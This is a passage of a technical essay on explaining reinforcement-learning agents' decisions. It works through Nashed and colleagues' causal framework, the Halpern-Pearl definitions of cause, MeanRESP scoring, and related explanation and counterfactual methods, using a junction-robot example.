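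Suppose B's value of 80 comes from two later rewards of 50 and 30. If we set B's value to −30 and change nothing else, Left is worth −30 + 0.4 × (−30) = −42. This is less than Right's −38.6, so the robot goes Right. B's value therefore seems to be a cause of going Left. But the model is now inconsistent, because B has a value of −30 while the rewards beyond it still add up to 80.

To make the model consistent, we would have to change one of those rewards or the chance of getting it, and the result may depend on which we change. Suppose the robot passes the place with the reward of 30 after D as well as after B, so D's −40 is a loss of 70 plus that gain of 30. Changing this shared reward from 30 to −80 lowers B to −30 and D to −150. Right is then worth −147.5, and the robot still goes Left. If we instead lower the 50, which only B leads to, until B is worth −30, the robot goes Right. B is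 worth −30 in both cases, so the question "What would the robot do if B were worth −30?" has no single answer.

Nashed and colleagues recognise that directly changing values breaks the Bellman equation, so for V-type explanations they use beam search and influence instead of the causal definition they apply to the other three types. They suggest there may be a way to change values while keeping some consistency, but leave it for future work. In their comparison of methods, they nevertheless mark their framework as causal without an exception for values. A V-type explanation from beam search should be read as a description of what makes up the action's value.

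### What an agent expects and what it intends

An agent with a complete MDP can work out where an action may lead, but many agents that learn by trial and error have only Q-values. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves that Q-values are not enough to recover the future states an agent expects. In its example, two routes both earn a total reward of 2. The Q-values are the same whichever route the agent expects to take afterwards, so nobody can infer the route from them.

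In their solution, the agent learns a belief map alongside its Q-values. For each action, the map holds the discounted number of times the agent expects to visit each later state and take each action there. The agent updates the map with the same rule as the Q-values, but adds a visit where the Q-value rule adds a reward. Weighting the expected visits by their rewards, as Khan and colleagues did for planned policies, then gives exactly the Q-value. This is guaranteed for agents that store the map and Q-values in tables and start both at zero, but not for neural networks.

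A belief map can reveal mistaken expectations. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent properly and another on a small, fixed set of past games. The second agent stopped taking cards too early because, as its map showed, it overestimated its chance of going bust on the next card. Simulating the game would show what tends to happen after taking a card, not what this agent had learned to expect.

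Listing every expected state would overwhelm most people. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) describes consequences in concepts the user knows and identifies which ones the agent treats as good or bad. It also limits the list by comparing the consequences of the fact and the foil. For the junction robot, the explanation might be "Left could bring a large gain or a loss, but Right would almost certainly bring a loss."

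A robot that goes Left expects to reach A more often than B, but it would be odd to say that it went Left in order to reach A. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes the outcomes an agent intends from those it merely foresees. An agent intends an outcome of its action if an alternative action would become just as good once it was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In the paper's example, a robot surgeon operates to save a patient, who dies. The robot did not intend the death, because withholding surgery would not have become as good as operating if it had also been certain to kill the patient.

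By this test, the robot intends to reach B, because Right would be worth 80 if it were certain to lead there, which is more than Left's 2. The robot only foresees A, because Right would be worth −50 if it were certain to lead to A. The test gives the same answer when the payoff beyond B is 70, where the influence score wrongly selects A. The test seems a better basis for a "because" sentence about future states, at least when there are few enough outcomes to test each one.

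### When the rewards will come

An action's value also doesn't show when its rewards will arrive. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) replace each Q-value with a list of the discounted rewards the agent expects at each of the next N steps, followed by one entry for all later rewards. The entries add up to the ordinary Q-value.

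In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points, or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the lists are:

| Direction | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

The totals show that Down is slightly better, but only the lists show that this is because its rewards come sooner. Both routes have 4 points in all, so without discounting the drone would have no reason to prefer either.

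Towers and colleagues retrained existing agents for three Atari games to produce these lists. In the runs with reported final scores, the retrained agents scored slightly higher than the originals (399 against 387 in Breakout, for example). Training was about 10% slower. For agents that look hundreds of steps ahead, each entry can cover several steps, which keeps the list short but makes the timing less exact.

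In Space Invaders, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps. It was confident about the timing of the next two, but its predictions for later ones were spread over several steps. We can also compare two actions by subtracting one's expected rewards from the other's. In Seaquest, a submarine game, firing immediately brought a reward sooner than waiting, but after that the agent expected the same rewards either way. A person who asked why the agent fired would learn that waiting would only have delayed the reward briefly.

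Splitting by time doesn't separate outcomes that arrive at the same step. For the junction robot, the list for Left would be 0 and then 2, which hides the possible gain of 80 and loss of 50. The method that Ruggeri and colleagues published in 2025 can separate such outcomes, because it predicts events as well as rewards for each future step. If we define reaching A and reaching B as events, it would give a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B after one step.

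## One causal model that produces all four types

Each method so far covers one part of an MDP. To measure importance, Elizalde's program compares the values of states, Juozapaitis's compares Q-values and Pouget's counts successful runs, so their results aren't on the same scale. Nashed and colleagues describe the agent's decision with a causal model and apply the same test for causes to state factors, rewards and transition probabilities. A designer can get a different type of explanation by changing which variables the test may alter. Future values fit the test less well, so Nashed and colleagues use the beam search described earlier for those.

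### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a tuple ⟨U, V, M⟩ with these parts:

- U is the context, a set of variables that the model takes as given. They can affect the outcome, but they cannot count as causes.
- V is the set of variables that the model calculates. These can be causes.
- M is a set of equations that determine each variable in V from the other variables.

To find out what a change would do, we set a variable to a new value, ignore its equation, and recalculate everything that depends on it.

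The designer decides which variables belong to the context. In Nashed and colleagues' example, a house fire needs oxygen, but few people would accept oxygen as the cause. A designer can therefore put oxygen in the context, where the test will never select it as a cause.

Most causal models of decision problems describe the world the agent acts in. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) write an MDP for managing a shop's stock in this way. Their equations determine each day's stock and profit from the manager's purchases and hidden factors such as demand. Their definition also includes a probability distribution over the hidden factors, because chance affects what happens in the shop.

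Nashed and colleagues model the planner's calculation instead. Once we fix the rewards and transition probabilities, the calculation always gives the same action, so it needs no such distribution. We can use their model to work out whether the junction robot would still have gone Left with different rewards, but not where it ended up, because the calculation ends when the robot has chosen its action.

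### Two graphs

We can draw a causal model as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables that depend on it. Nashed and colleagues use two graphs.

The graph for F-type explanations has three layers. The state factors determine the state, and the state determines the action. The rest of the MDP is in the context, so the policy is fixed.

The other graph covers rewards, transition probabilities and values. The agent's current state is fixed, and only the discount factor is in the context. The equations come from value iteration. The rewards and transition probabilities determine the values of later states, which determine the values of earlier ones, and so on back to the current action. When the agent moves to a new state, the program builds a new graph.

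A designer can also move variables from V into the context. If all the rewards are in the context, for instance, only transition probabilities can be causes, so the explanation is T-type. Moving variables into the context also makes the search faster because there are fewer variables to change.

### A missing reward in the printed equation

The last step in the second graph is to choose the action. The 2025 article gives this equation for it, as does the 2022 preprint:

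$$\pi(s)=a_k \iff \sum_{s'} T(s,a_k,s')\,V(s') = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s')$$

This equation compares actions only by the values of the states they lead to, ignoring the immediate reward. It still gives the right action when every action has the same expected immediate reward. The simplified junction robot gets no reward for leaving the junction in either direction, so the equation correctly gives Left.

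It can fail when immediate rewards differ. Suppose one action pays 10 now and leads to a state worth 0, while another pays nothing now and leads to a state worth 5. The first is worth 10 and the second is worth at most 5, but the printed equation selects the second. The correct equation compares Q-values, which include the immediate reward:

$$\pi(s)=a_k \iff Q(s,a_k)=\max_a Q(s,a)$$

A program that used the printed formula would also give bad explanations. Changing the 10 would not directly affect the choice, so the most obvious reason for the action might never count as a cause. The mistake is probably only in the formula, since the article's equation for the value of a state includes the reward.

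### When a variable counts as a cause

The simplest test for a cause is to change it and see whether the event still happens. This fails when an event has two sufficient reasons, as with the robot that slowed down on a wet, poorly lit floor. Take a car that stops if there is an obstacle ahead or the traffic light is red, and suppose both are true:

| Obstacle | Light | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Red | Stops (current) |
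| No | Red | Stops |
| Yes | Green | Stops |
| No | Green | Drives on |

Changing either factor alone makes no difference, so by the simple test the car stopped for no reason.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl solve this by letting us change other variables as well. If the light were green, the car would stop only because of the obstacle, so the obstacle counts as a cause. The variables we set to reveal a cause are called its witness set, which here contains only the light.

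Nashed and colleagues use a version of this definition called a weak cause. Let φ be the event, X the variables we suspect and x their actual values. Then X = x is a weak cause of φ if:

1. X = x and φ are both true.
2. There is a witness set W outside X, with values w for W and different values x′ for X, that meets two conditions:
   - **A.** With X = x′ and W = w, φ is false.
   - **B.** With X = x, φ stays true when we set W, or any part of W, to its values in w. It also stays true if we hold any of the remaining variables, Z, at their actual values.

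In symbols, with z* for the actual values of Z and w|<sub>W′</sub> for the part of w that concerns W′:

$$\text{A:}\quad X=x',\; W=w \;\Rightarrow\; \neg\varphi$$

$$\text{B:}\quad X=x,\; W'=w|_{W'},\; Z=z^{*} \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi \quad \text{for all } W'\subseteq W,\; Z\subseteq V\setminus(X\cup W)$$

Condition A checks that the suspected cause X can make a difference, and condition B checks that the difference comes from X rather than from the witness set. Suppose we suspect the car's radio, which is on. If we turn it off, remove the obstacle and make the light green, the car drives on, so condition A holds. But the car would also drive on if we changed only the obstacle and the light and left the radio on, so condition B fails and the radio is not a cause.

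The 2025 article words condition B as if Z could take any values, not just its actual ones. Read literally, this wording would exclude causes that the article reports. For example, the junction robot's position could not be a cause of going Left, because adding a service point would make the robot repair itself instead. The article's algorithms and the preprint's definition both use the actual values.

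A weak cause can contain irrelevant variables. In Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations*, an arsonist dropping a lit match and sneezing is a weak cause of a forest fire, even though the sneeze contributes nothing. An actual cause is a weak cause that stops being one if we remove any variable. The obstacle alone is an actual cause of the car's stop, while the obstacle and the radio together are only a weak cause.

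### Responsibility

To compare causes, Nashed and colleagues start from a score that Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed in 2004. The responsibility of a cause with witness set W is:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+|W|}$$

|W| is the number of variables in the witness set. If the light is green and the car stops for an obstacle, the obstacle needs no witness and has a responsibility of 1. If the light is red as well, the obstacle needs one witness and has a responsibility of 1/2. With a third sufficient reason to stop, such as a police officer's signal, it would need two witnesses and have a responsibility of 1/3.

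This fits the intuition that one of many sufficient reasons deserves less credit than a reason that acts alone. But it leaves many causes tied, because every cause that needs no witness scores 1, even if changing it would rarely alter the action.

### MeanRESP, step by step

MeanRESP is the algorithm that Nashed and colleagues use to find weak causes and score them. It builds on a method that Bertossi and colleagues developed in 2020 to explain the outputs of classifiers. Its inputs are the variables, their current values and a way to find the agent's action for any other values. It then works as follows:

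1. Choose a set X of variables to test.
2. Set the size of the witness set, β, to 0.
3. Set a total σ and a counter t to 0.
4. Go through every witness set of size β and every combination of values for it. Add 1 to t for each combination.
5. Check condition B. Leave X alone and apply every possible part of the witness set's new values. If the action ever changes, skip to the next combination.
6. Check condition A. Apply all of the witness set's new values and try each alternative value of X. Each time the action changes, add 1/|D(X)| to σ, where |D(X)| is the number of values X can have.
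7. After the last combination, calculate the score ρ = σ / (t(1 + β)).
8. If ρ is above 0, record X as a weak cause and move on to the next X. Otherwise, increase β by 1 and go back to step 3.

For the car, let X be the obstacle. The algorithm checks three cases:

| β | Witness | Action with obstacle | Action without obstacle | Added to σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Stops | Stops | 0 |
| 1 | Light red | Stops | Stops | 0 |
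| 1 | Light green | Stops | Drives on | 0.5 |

With β = 0, removing the obstacle changes nothing, so the score is 0 and the algorithm continues. With β = 1, there are two cases, because the light can be red or green. The car stops for the obstacle in both, so condition B holds. Only the green light lets the obstacle make a difference, and this adds 1/2 because the obstacle has two possible values, yes and no. The score is:

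$$\rho = \frac{0.5}{2 \times (1+1)} = \frac{0.5}{2 \times 2} = 0.125$$

The red light also scores 0.125, since the two factors play the same part in the policy.

MeanRESP also tests the obstacle and the red light together. The pair needs no witness, and one of its four combinations of values (no obstacle and a green light) makes the car drive on, so the pair scores 0.25. A program that reported only the highest-scoring set would therefore cite both factors. This seems the right explanation for a passenger, who might otherwise expect the car to move as soon as the obstacle is gone. But a program that kept only actual causes would discard the pair, because each factor is a weak cause by itself.

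The same procedure works for rewards and transition probabilities, except that each check means solving at least part of the MDP again.

### What the scores depend on

MeanRESP's scores differ from Chockler and Halpern's. An obstacle in front of a green light has a responsibility of 1 by their formula but a MeanRESP score of 0.5. The algorithm divides by the number of values a variable can have, including its current one, so a yes-or-no variable can score at most 0.5, while a variable with 20 values can score up to 0.95. Dividing by the number of alternative values would remove this bias, because any variable whose alternatives all changed the action would score 1.

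The score of a reward also depends on the limits the designer sets. Suppose the payoff beyond D at the robot's junction can range from −100 to 100 in steps of 10. Ten of the 21 values would send the robot Right, so the score is 10/21, or about 0.48. If we raise the upper limit to 200, the score becomes 20/31, or about 0.65, although the robot and the building are unchanged. We should therefore not read much into a small difference between two scores.

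The article is inconsistent about when the search stops. Its pseudocode stops at the smallest witness set that works, as in the steps above, but the text describes this version as counting witness sets of every size. For a car that faces an obstacle and a green light, stopping early gives a score of 0.5. A more general version in the article adds up the results for all sizes and gives 0.625. (Because of a misprint, the pseudocode for that version counts the changes that leave the action the same instead of those that alter it.) Nashed and colleagues see no clear reason in principle to prefer either approach, but scores are comparable only if they are computed with the same one.

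Using two separate graphs can also hide causes, although Nashed and colleagues write that one large graph would allow no additional kinds of inference and would take longer to analyse. Suppose a robot slows down if the floor is wet or if the penalty for speeding is high, and both are true. The graph for state factors holds the penalty fixed, so drying the floor has no effect, and the graph for rewards holds the floor fixed, so lowering the penalty has no effect. Neither graph therefore identifies a cause. In a combined graph, the wet floor and the high penalty could each serve as the witness for the other, so both would be causes.

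*Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) points out that something can be a cause in one causal model and not in another. MeanRESP can therefore return an empty result even when the agent had a reason of that type, because another reason, which the designer put in the context, may have been enough by itself.

### Other definitions of cause

Halpern and Pearl have published more than one definition of cause, and the choice of definition can change the explanation. The definition of weak cause above is their updated version from 2005. In their original definition, condition B applies only to the complete witness set, not to its parts.

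For example, suppose a car stops if the light is red, or if a pedestrian is waiting at a marked crossing. The light is red and a pedestrian is waiting, but there is no crossing. Under the original definition, the pedestrian is a cause of the stop, because if the light were green and there were a crossing, the car would stop with the pedestrian there and drive on without. The updated definition also requires the car to stop when we make only part of this change. If we change only the light to green, the car drives on, so the pedestrian is not a cause. This is the better answer, because the pedestrian had nothing to do with the stop.

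MeanRESP can use either definition. Nashed and colleagues scored state factors with both in 60 states from each of four environments, and found that the scores were related but far from identical:

| Environment | Correlation between the two sets of scores |
|---|---|
| Highway driving | 0.80 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.74 |
| Blackjack | 0.66 |
| Taxi | 0.39 |

The same experiment compared both with Shapley values, a way of dividing a model's output among its inputs.

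In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), Halpern proposed a third definition, in which witnesses must keep their actual values. We could then no longer turn the light green to test the obstacle. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) applies this rule to a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started, and finds that only the two together are a cause. For the car, the only cause would be the obstacle and the red light together.

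Nashed and colleagues leave out this modified definition. Using it would make little difference to an explanation that lists every reason, because the parts of a cause in the modified definition play much the same role as whole causes in the older ones. It would matter if a program reported only one cause, because the passenger would then always get both reasons for the stop.

There is no consensus on which definition is correct. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the updated definition by far the best known, but develops twelve definitions and compares several of them with Halpern and Pearl's. For explanations, it may be better to judge definitions by how much they help people, but the article's experiments with people did not compare definitions.

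### When the results are exact

The graph for state factors gives exact results for any MDP with discrete states. The graph for rewards and transitions is harder to analyse because it can contain loops, and the methods only work on graphs without them. For example, if a robot can move back and forth between two cells, the value of each cell depends on the value of the other.

A task with a fixed number of steps avoids the problem. The program can make a separate copy of each cell for each step, so the value of one cell with three steps left depends on the value of the other with two steps left. Nashed and colleagues prove that this unrolled graph keeps all the cause-and-effect relationships in the agent's choice of action.

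The program tries only a finite list of rewards and probabilities, so its results are exact only for the values on that list. If the robot would choose a different action only for a reward between 12 and 18, a list of multiples of 10 would miss that change.

When a task has no fixed end, the program looks only a limited number of steps ahead. It discards the states that the agent cannot reach in that many steps and keeps only the arrows from more distant states to nearer ones. This removes the loops but can also remove real causes. For example, if a robot goes to a service point because it can earn a reward there repeatedly, the shortened graph may contain only part of its reason.

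### The cost of an exact search

To test one of n variables that have d values each, MeanRESP can leave each of the other variables alone or set it to any of its d values, which gives up to (d + 1)<sup>n−1</sup> cases to try. With eight variables, there are up to 2,187 cases if each has two values, about 19 million if each has ten and 1.8 billion if each has twenty. Each case can also require many checks of condition B.

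The article also gives an older kind of exact method, which works backwards through the layers of the graph. Its worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of states multiplied by the number of actions, a product of 3,888 for the robot problem. Nashed and colleagues admit that such limits look hopeless, but point out that real problems are usually much easier because most actions lead to only a few states and the program can remove every variable that has no path to the action.

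Sampling is the more practical solution. Monte Carlo MeanRESP tests randomly chosen witness sets and values instead of all of them. It never reports a false cause, because it counts a case only after checking that both conditions hold, and one such case proves that something is a weak cause.

It can miss a cause, however. If the true score is ρ, the probability of missing it after n independent samples is at most:

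$$(1-\rho)^n$$

For a score of 0.1 and 50 samples, this is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. Weak influences need many more samples. With a score of 0.01, the limit after 50 samples is about 61%, and bringing it below 1% takes 459 samples.

This guarantee doesn't help if the designer has ruled out the necessary witness sets. To save time, a program can limit the size of W. If the limit is 0 and the car faces both an obstacle and a red light, the program can find that the two together are a cause, but never that either is a cause by itself, however many samples it draws.

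An accurate score takes longer than finding the cause. Mahmud, Nashed and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Causal Responsibility for Explaining Autonomous Behavior*, analysed the errors in sampled scores, and the 2025 article gives this limit:

$$P\big(|\hat\rho-\rho| \ge \sqrt{\varepsilon\rho}\,\big) \le 2e^{-\varepsilon n/3k}$$

Here ρ̂ is the estimated score, ε sets the size of the error and k is the number of variables outside X. For one of eight factors with a true score of 0.1, it takes about 3,100 samples to guarantee an error below 0.05 with 95% probability. In practice, Nashed and colleagues saw few significant changes after roughly 2,000 samples.

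Even small errors in the estimated scores can change which causes a person is told about. In tests on Lunar Lander, the estimates quickly came close to the exact scores, but their order took longer to settle because some scores were nearly equal. The strongest causes are usually identified early. For one output of a program that classified politicians by their votes on 16 issues, the top two causes were correct after 10 samples, the top three after 50 and all five after 95.

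### How long it takes

Nashed and colleagues timed both versions on Lunar Lander, with 2 to 8 factors and 2 to 20 values per factor. The exact version's running time rose steeply as they added factors or values, while the sampled version remained efficient. They tested only single-factor causes, which favours the exact version, so sampling would probably have a larger advantage in a full search.

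The trend is more informative than the exact times, which are harder to interpret. The time axis on one plot goes up to ten million seconds, or nearly four months, yet according to the article, the results are averages over 60 trials and all the experiments ran on a laptop.

The timings for sampling also depend on knowing the exact scores, which a working system wouldn't have. Nashed and colleagues took 10,000 samples for each problem and measured the time until the total error relative to the exact scores fell below 0.01 and stayed there. A robot that has to answer a passenger would need another way to decide when to stop sampling, which they leave as an open problem.

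### An earlier model of what actions do

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, had already used structural causal models to explain agents that learn by trial and error and have no explicit model of the world. Their main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine state variables.

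The action influence model describes the game rather than the agent's calculation. Each arrow between two variables belongs to an action. Building a supply depot, for example, increases the number of depots, which later helps the agent destroy enemy units and buildings. A person draws the arrows, and the program learns the equations from the agent's experience during training.

To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from that action to the variables that earn rewards. It keeps only the first and last links in the chain, so the explanation gives an immediate reason and a goal. To explain why the agent did not take another action, it compares the chains for the two actions and keeps the differences.

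In one example, someone asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The answer is that a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. But barracks serve the same goal, so the goal doesn't explain why the agent chose a depot over barracks. The difference is that the agent has one depot and the preferred number in the model is three, but the answer leaves out both numbers.

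Madumal and colleagues tested whether the learned equations could predict the agent's next action. The table gives the best result from three ways of learning the equations:

| Environment | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 94.7% |
| CartPole | 86.0% |
| Taxi | 74.2% |
| Lunar Lander | 72.1% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% |

The result for StarCraft II is impressive, but in Taxi the model mispredicts one action in four. This is a serious weakness because the program can then explain an action that its model would not have predicted. MeanRESP avoids this problem for state factors by using the agent's actual policy to find the action in each altered state.

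The explanations nevertheless helped people. Madumal and colleagues divided 120 participants into four equal groups and asked them to predict the StarCraft agent's next action in eight clips. A correct answer earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1:

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
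| None | 8.53 |

Only the simpler causal explanations did significantly better than both the list of variables and no explanation. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little from watching the game. The differences in trust were not significant.

A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), builds on the same kind of model. According to the survey *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022), the follow-up replaces the learned equations with a decision tree because the equations predicted actions poorly, but a person still has to draw the causal graph.

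Nashed and colleagues object that the approach needs this graph in advance, works only with a discrete set of actions and requires chains that end in a reward. Their own graph for rewards and transitions follows directly from the equations of the MDP, so no one has to draw it by hand. But it requires a complete MDP, which the StarCraft agent does not have.

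## What each type can answer, and where the classification is unclear

MeanRESP runs the same test on every kind of variable, but it changes the agent's state for an F-type explanation and the agent's model of the world for an R-type or T-type one. A person can therefore check an F-type explanation by putting the robot in a different state and watching what it does. To check an R-type or T-type explanation, an engineer has to change the model and solve it again. The robot plans with the numbers in its model, so if someone removed the loss beyond D from the building without updating the model, the robot would still go Left.

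### Nine scenarios for one robot

Nashed and colleagues illustrate the types with nine scenarios from the full robot problem. The reward is −1 for an ordinary step and −10 for a breakdown or a dangerous place. Unless the table lists different ones, the other rewards are −50 for the route onward from A, 80 for B, 100 for C and −40 for D.

| No. | Type | Situation | Reward for a repair | Action | Causes and scores |
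|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | Service point two cells before the junction, 5 steps to failure | 2 | Repair | Kind of place 0.64 |
| 2 | F | One cell before the junction, 4 steps to failure | 2 | Up | Kind of place 0.50, location 0.26 |
| 3 | F | Junction, 3 steps to failure | 2 | Left | Location 0.60, kind of place 0.50 |
| 4 | F | Cell A, 2 steps to failure, 90 beyond A | −1 | Left | Time to failure 0.85, location 0.68, kind of place 0.60 |
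| 5 | R | Junction, 3 steps to failure | −1 | Left | Payoff beyond D 0.55, beyond B 0.30 |
| 6 | R | Junction, 3 steps to failure | 2 | Left | Payoff beyond D 0.55 |
| 7 | T | Junction, 3 steps to failure, 80 beyond both A and B, 70 beyond D | −1 | Left | Right's probabilities 0.66 |
| 8 | T | Junction, 3 steps to failure | −1 | Left | Right's probabilities 0.66, Left's 0.56 |
| 9 | V | Junction, 3 steps to failure | −1 | Left | Most influential future: the 80 beyond B |

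Scenarios 5, 8 and 9 have the same robot, building and numbers, so they give three explanations of one decision. The R-type explanation would help an engineer who suspects a mistyped payoff, and the T-type one would help someone who knows how often Right actually leads to D. The V-type explanation suits an observer who wants to know what the robot is trying to reach. It is easy to mistake for a prediction, but the robot has a 60% chance of losing 50 instead.

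In scenario 4, the robot turns away from a payoff of 90, which would look like a mistake to an observer who considered only the payoffs. The time to failure explains the turn, because the robot is close to breaking down and there is a service point to its left.

The exact scores should be treated with some caution. Time to failure has six possible values, and the printed algorithm divides by that number, so the score could be at most 5/6, or about 0.83. Nashed and colleagues report 0.85, so they presumably used another version of the algorithm.

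Scenarios 7 and 8 differ only in their rewards, yet they have different T-type explanations. A designer who changes the rewards therefore can't assume that the old T-type explanations still hold.

### The repair loophole

In scenario 6, a repair gives a reward of 2 instead of a penalty of 1. The robot goes Left to reach the service point and repairs itself there repeatedly. According to Nashed and colleagues, it never collects the reward of 80, so that reward is no longer a cause. They present this as a good example of their method finding a poorly specified objective.

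The explanation by itself would not reveal the actual mistake, which is the reward for repairs, because it does not mention that reward. The robot's owner would learn that the robot went Left because the way on from D carries a penalty of 40, which was already the main reason in scenario 5, with the same score. Only someone who compared the two scenarios would notice that the 80 no longer appears.

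By the article's own definition of a weak cause, the repair reward should count as one. If the payoff beyond B falls to −100, the robot still goes Left when the repair reward is 2 but goes Right when it is −1. The repair reward is therefore a cause, with the payoff beyond B as its witness, and the payoff beyond B is also a cause, with the repair reward as its witness. Nashed and colleagues may have left the repair reward out of the search or counted only causes that need no witness.

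The owner would do better to ask why the robot repaired itself a second time. A large enough cut in the repair reward would prevent the second repair, and the test would detect this without a witness.

### Where the situation ends and the world begins

Whether a fact counts as part of the agent's situation or part of its world depends partly on how the designer describes a state. Suppose a robot slows down because a floor is slippery. The explanation is F-type if the designer made "wet or dry" a state factor, but T-type if the model has one fixed chance of slipping for the whole building. Similarly, a taxi might accept a passenger because fares are higher at night. That explanation is F-type if the time of day is a state factor, and R-type if the model covers only the night shift and its fares are constants.

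The kind of place in scenarios 2 and 3 is one such case. It is one of Nashed and colleagues' state factors, so they count a different kind of place as a change of situation. But the map fixes the kind of place, so a person watching the robot would see a different kind as a change to the world.

Designers can reasonably put whatever varies during the agent's work into the state and whatever stays constant into the model. A listener can then tell from the type of explanation whether the reason could change tomorrow or will hold until someone changes the building or the task.

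### Why a chance outcome happened

None of the four types can explain why an action with several possible results had the result it did. Other researchers study outcomes, but they ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a patient whose blood sugar rises after a dose of insulin, an unlikely result. A doctor may want to know how this patient, rather than an average one, would have responded to another treatment.

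To answer this, we need to separate chance from the rest of the model. A common way is the Gumbel-max model, which Oberst and Sontag introduced in 2019:

$$s_{t+1} = \arg\max_{s}\,\big[\log P(s \mid s_t, a_t) + G_s\big]$$

G<sub>s</sub> is a random number for each possible next state, drawn from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. The state with the highest total is the one that occurs, and over many draws this reproduces the MDP's transition probabilities. The counterfactual then takes three steps:

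1. Keep only the random numbers that would have produced what really happened.
2. Change the action.
3. Use the same random numbers to work out the new result.

Suppose the robot could also have gone Left carefully, with a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of B. It went Left in the ordinary way and landed in A. Given that outcome, the Gumbel-max model raises the chance that going carefully would also have led to A from 30% to 50%, because whatever sent the robot to A might have done so anyway.

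That number depends on the model of chance as well as on the MDP. In the Gumbel-max model, all the luck that sends the careful robot to A would also send the ordinary robot there, which gives 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%. In another model, none of it would, which gives 0%. Both models match every transition probability, so no amount of data on how often each result occurs can distinguish them. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, counterfactuals in MDPs have no unique answer.

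They also prove that if the actual and alternative actions have no possible results in common, the observed result doesn't affect the counterfactual, and the alternative keeps its original probabilities. This applies to the junction robot, because Left leads to A or B and Right leads to C or D. If the robot goes Left and lands in A, Right would still have had a 99% chance of leading to D.

Over many steps, an imagined path can drift so far from the real one that it no longer depends on what happened to this patient. Kazemi and colleagues prevent this by removing actions that would end that dependence. In tests on a grid world, an epidemic model and a model of sepsis treatment, they still found alternatives that were optimal or nearly optimal.

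In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) ask how a different action would have changed the outcome. In one simulated case, a clinician and an AI assistant treated a patient with sepsis, and the treatment failed. At step 10, the clinician followed the AI's advice to use mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had instead given drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had about an 82% chance of success.

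The researchers divide this effect into two parts. They first calculate what would have happened if the patient had still received ventilation at step 10, but the clinician and the AI had later acted as they would have after giving the drugs. The change in later actions accounts for about 37 of the 82 percentage points, and the drugs' influence on the patient's condition accounts for the other 45. To get a single answer, the researchers must also assume something about how chance works, as Kazemi and colleagues do.

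This kind of analysis could tell the robot's owner whether another action would have avoided the loss. It couldn't explain why going Left led to A rather than B, because the two cases differ only in a random number that nobody observes. A more detailed model might help. If a door on the way to B is sometimes shut, the designer could add the door as a state factor, which would then explain part of what looked like chance.

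A risk is easier to explain than a single event. In the taxi problem that Schmidt and colleagues use, the taxi has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic on every move. Their method can identify the conditions that put the taxi at high risk of running out of charge, but it can't explain why the taxi got stuck on a particular trip.

### Parts of the model without a type

Nashed and colleagues write that each type focuses on one component of the MDP tuple, ⟨S, A, T, R, d, γ⟩. This fits rewards (R) and transition probabilities (T), and state factors make up the states in S. But values are not in the tuple, and no type covers its actions, start distribution or discount factor.

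Leaving out the start distribution does no harm when a solver computes the best action for every state, because the start distribution does not appear in the Bellman equation. The discount factor matters more because it can change which action is best. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 10 now or 12 two steps later. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 9.72, so the agent takes the 10. With γ = 0.95, it is worth 10.83, so the agent waits. "Because it gives little weight to later rewards" is a sensible explanation for taking the 10, but it fits none of the four types. Nashed and colleagues put the discount factor in the context because they think people are unlikely to consider it a direct cause of behaviour.

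An explanation can also give future actions as the reason for a choice. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a course adviser, built by Dodson and colleagues in 2011, that can recommend a course because it will allow the student to take certain other courses later. Calling this explanation V-type would stretch the definition, because we would have to treat "allowed to take the course" as a feature of a future state.

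The definition also requires every part of the explanans to come from one class. "The robot went Left because Right almost always leads to D, where the reward is −40" contains both a probability and a reward, so it does not belong to any single type. It is probably still the best short explanation of why the robot didn't go Right, since neither the probability nor the reward is enough alone.

### Citing one thing and measuring another

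A method may cite one thing in its explanations but choose what to cite by measuring something else. The table compares what is cited with what is measured for several methods that Nashed and colleagues classify.

| Method | Type | What the explanation cites | How the method chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizalde and colleagues | F | A current state factor | Change in the state's value |
| Russell and Santos | F | State factors | Influence on immediate reward |
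| Khan and colleagues | R | Expected visits to future states | Visits multiplied by reward |
| Pouget and colleagues | V | States where the agent's decision matters | Successes and failures in test runs |
| Nashed and colleagues, for values | V | State factors of future states | Share of the current state's value |

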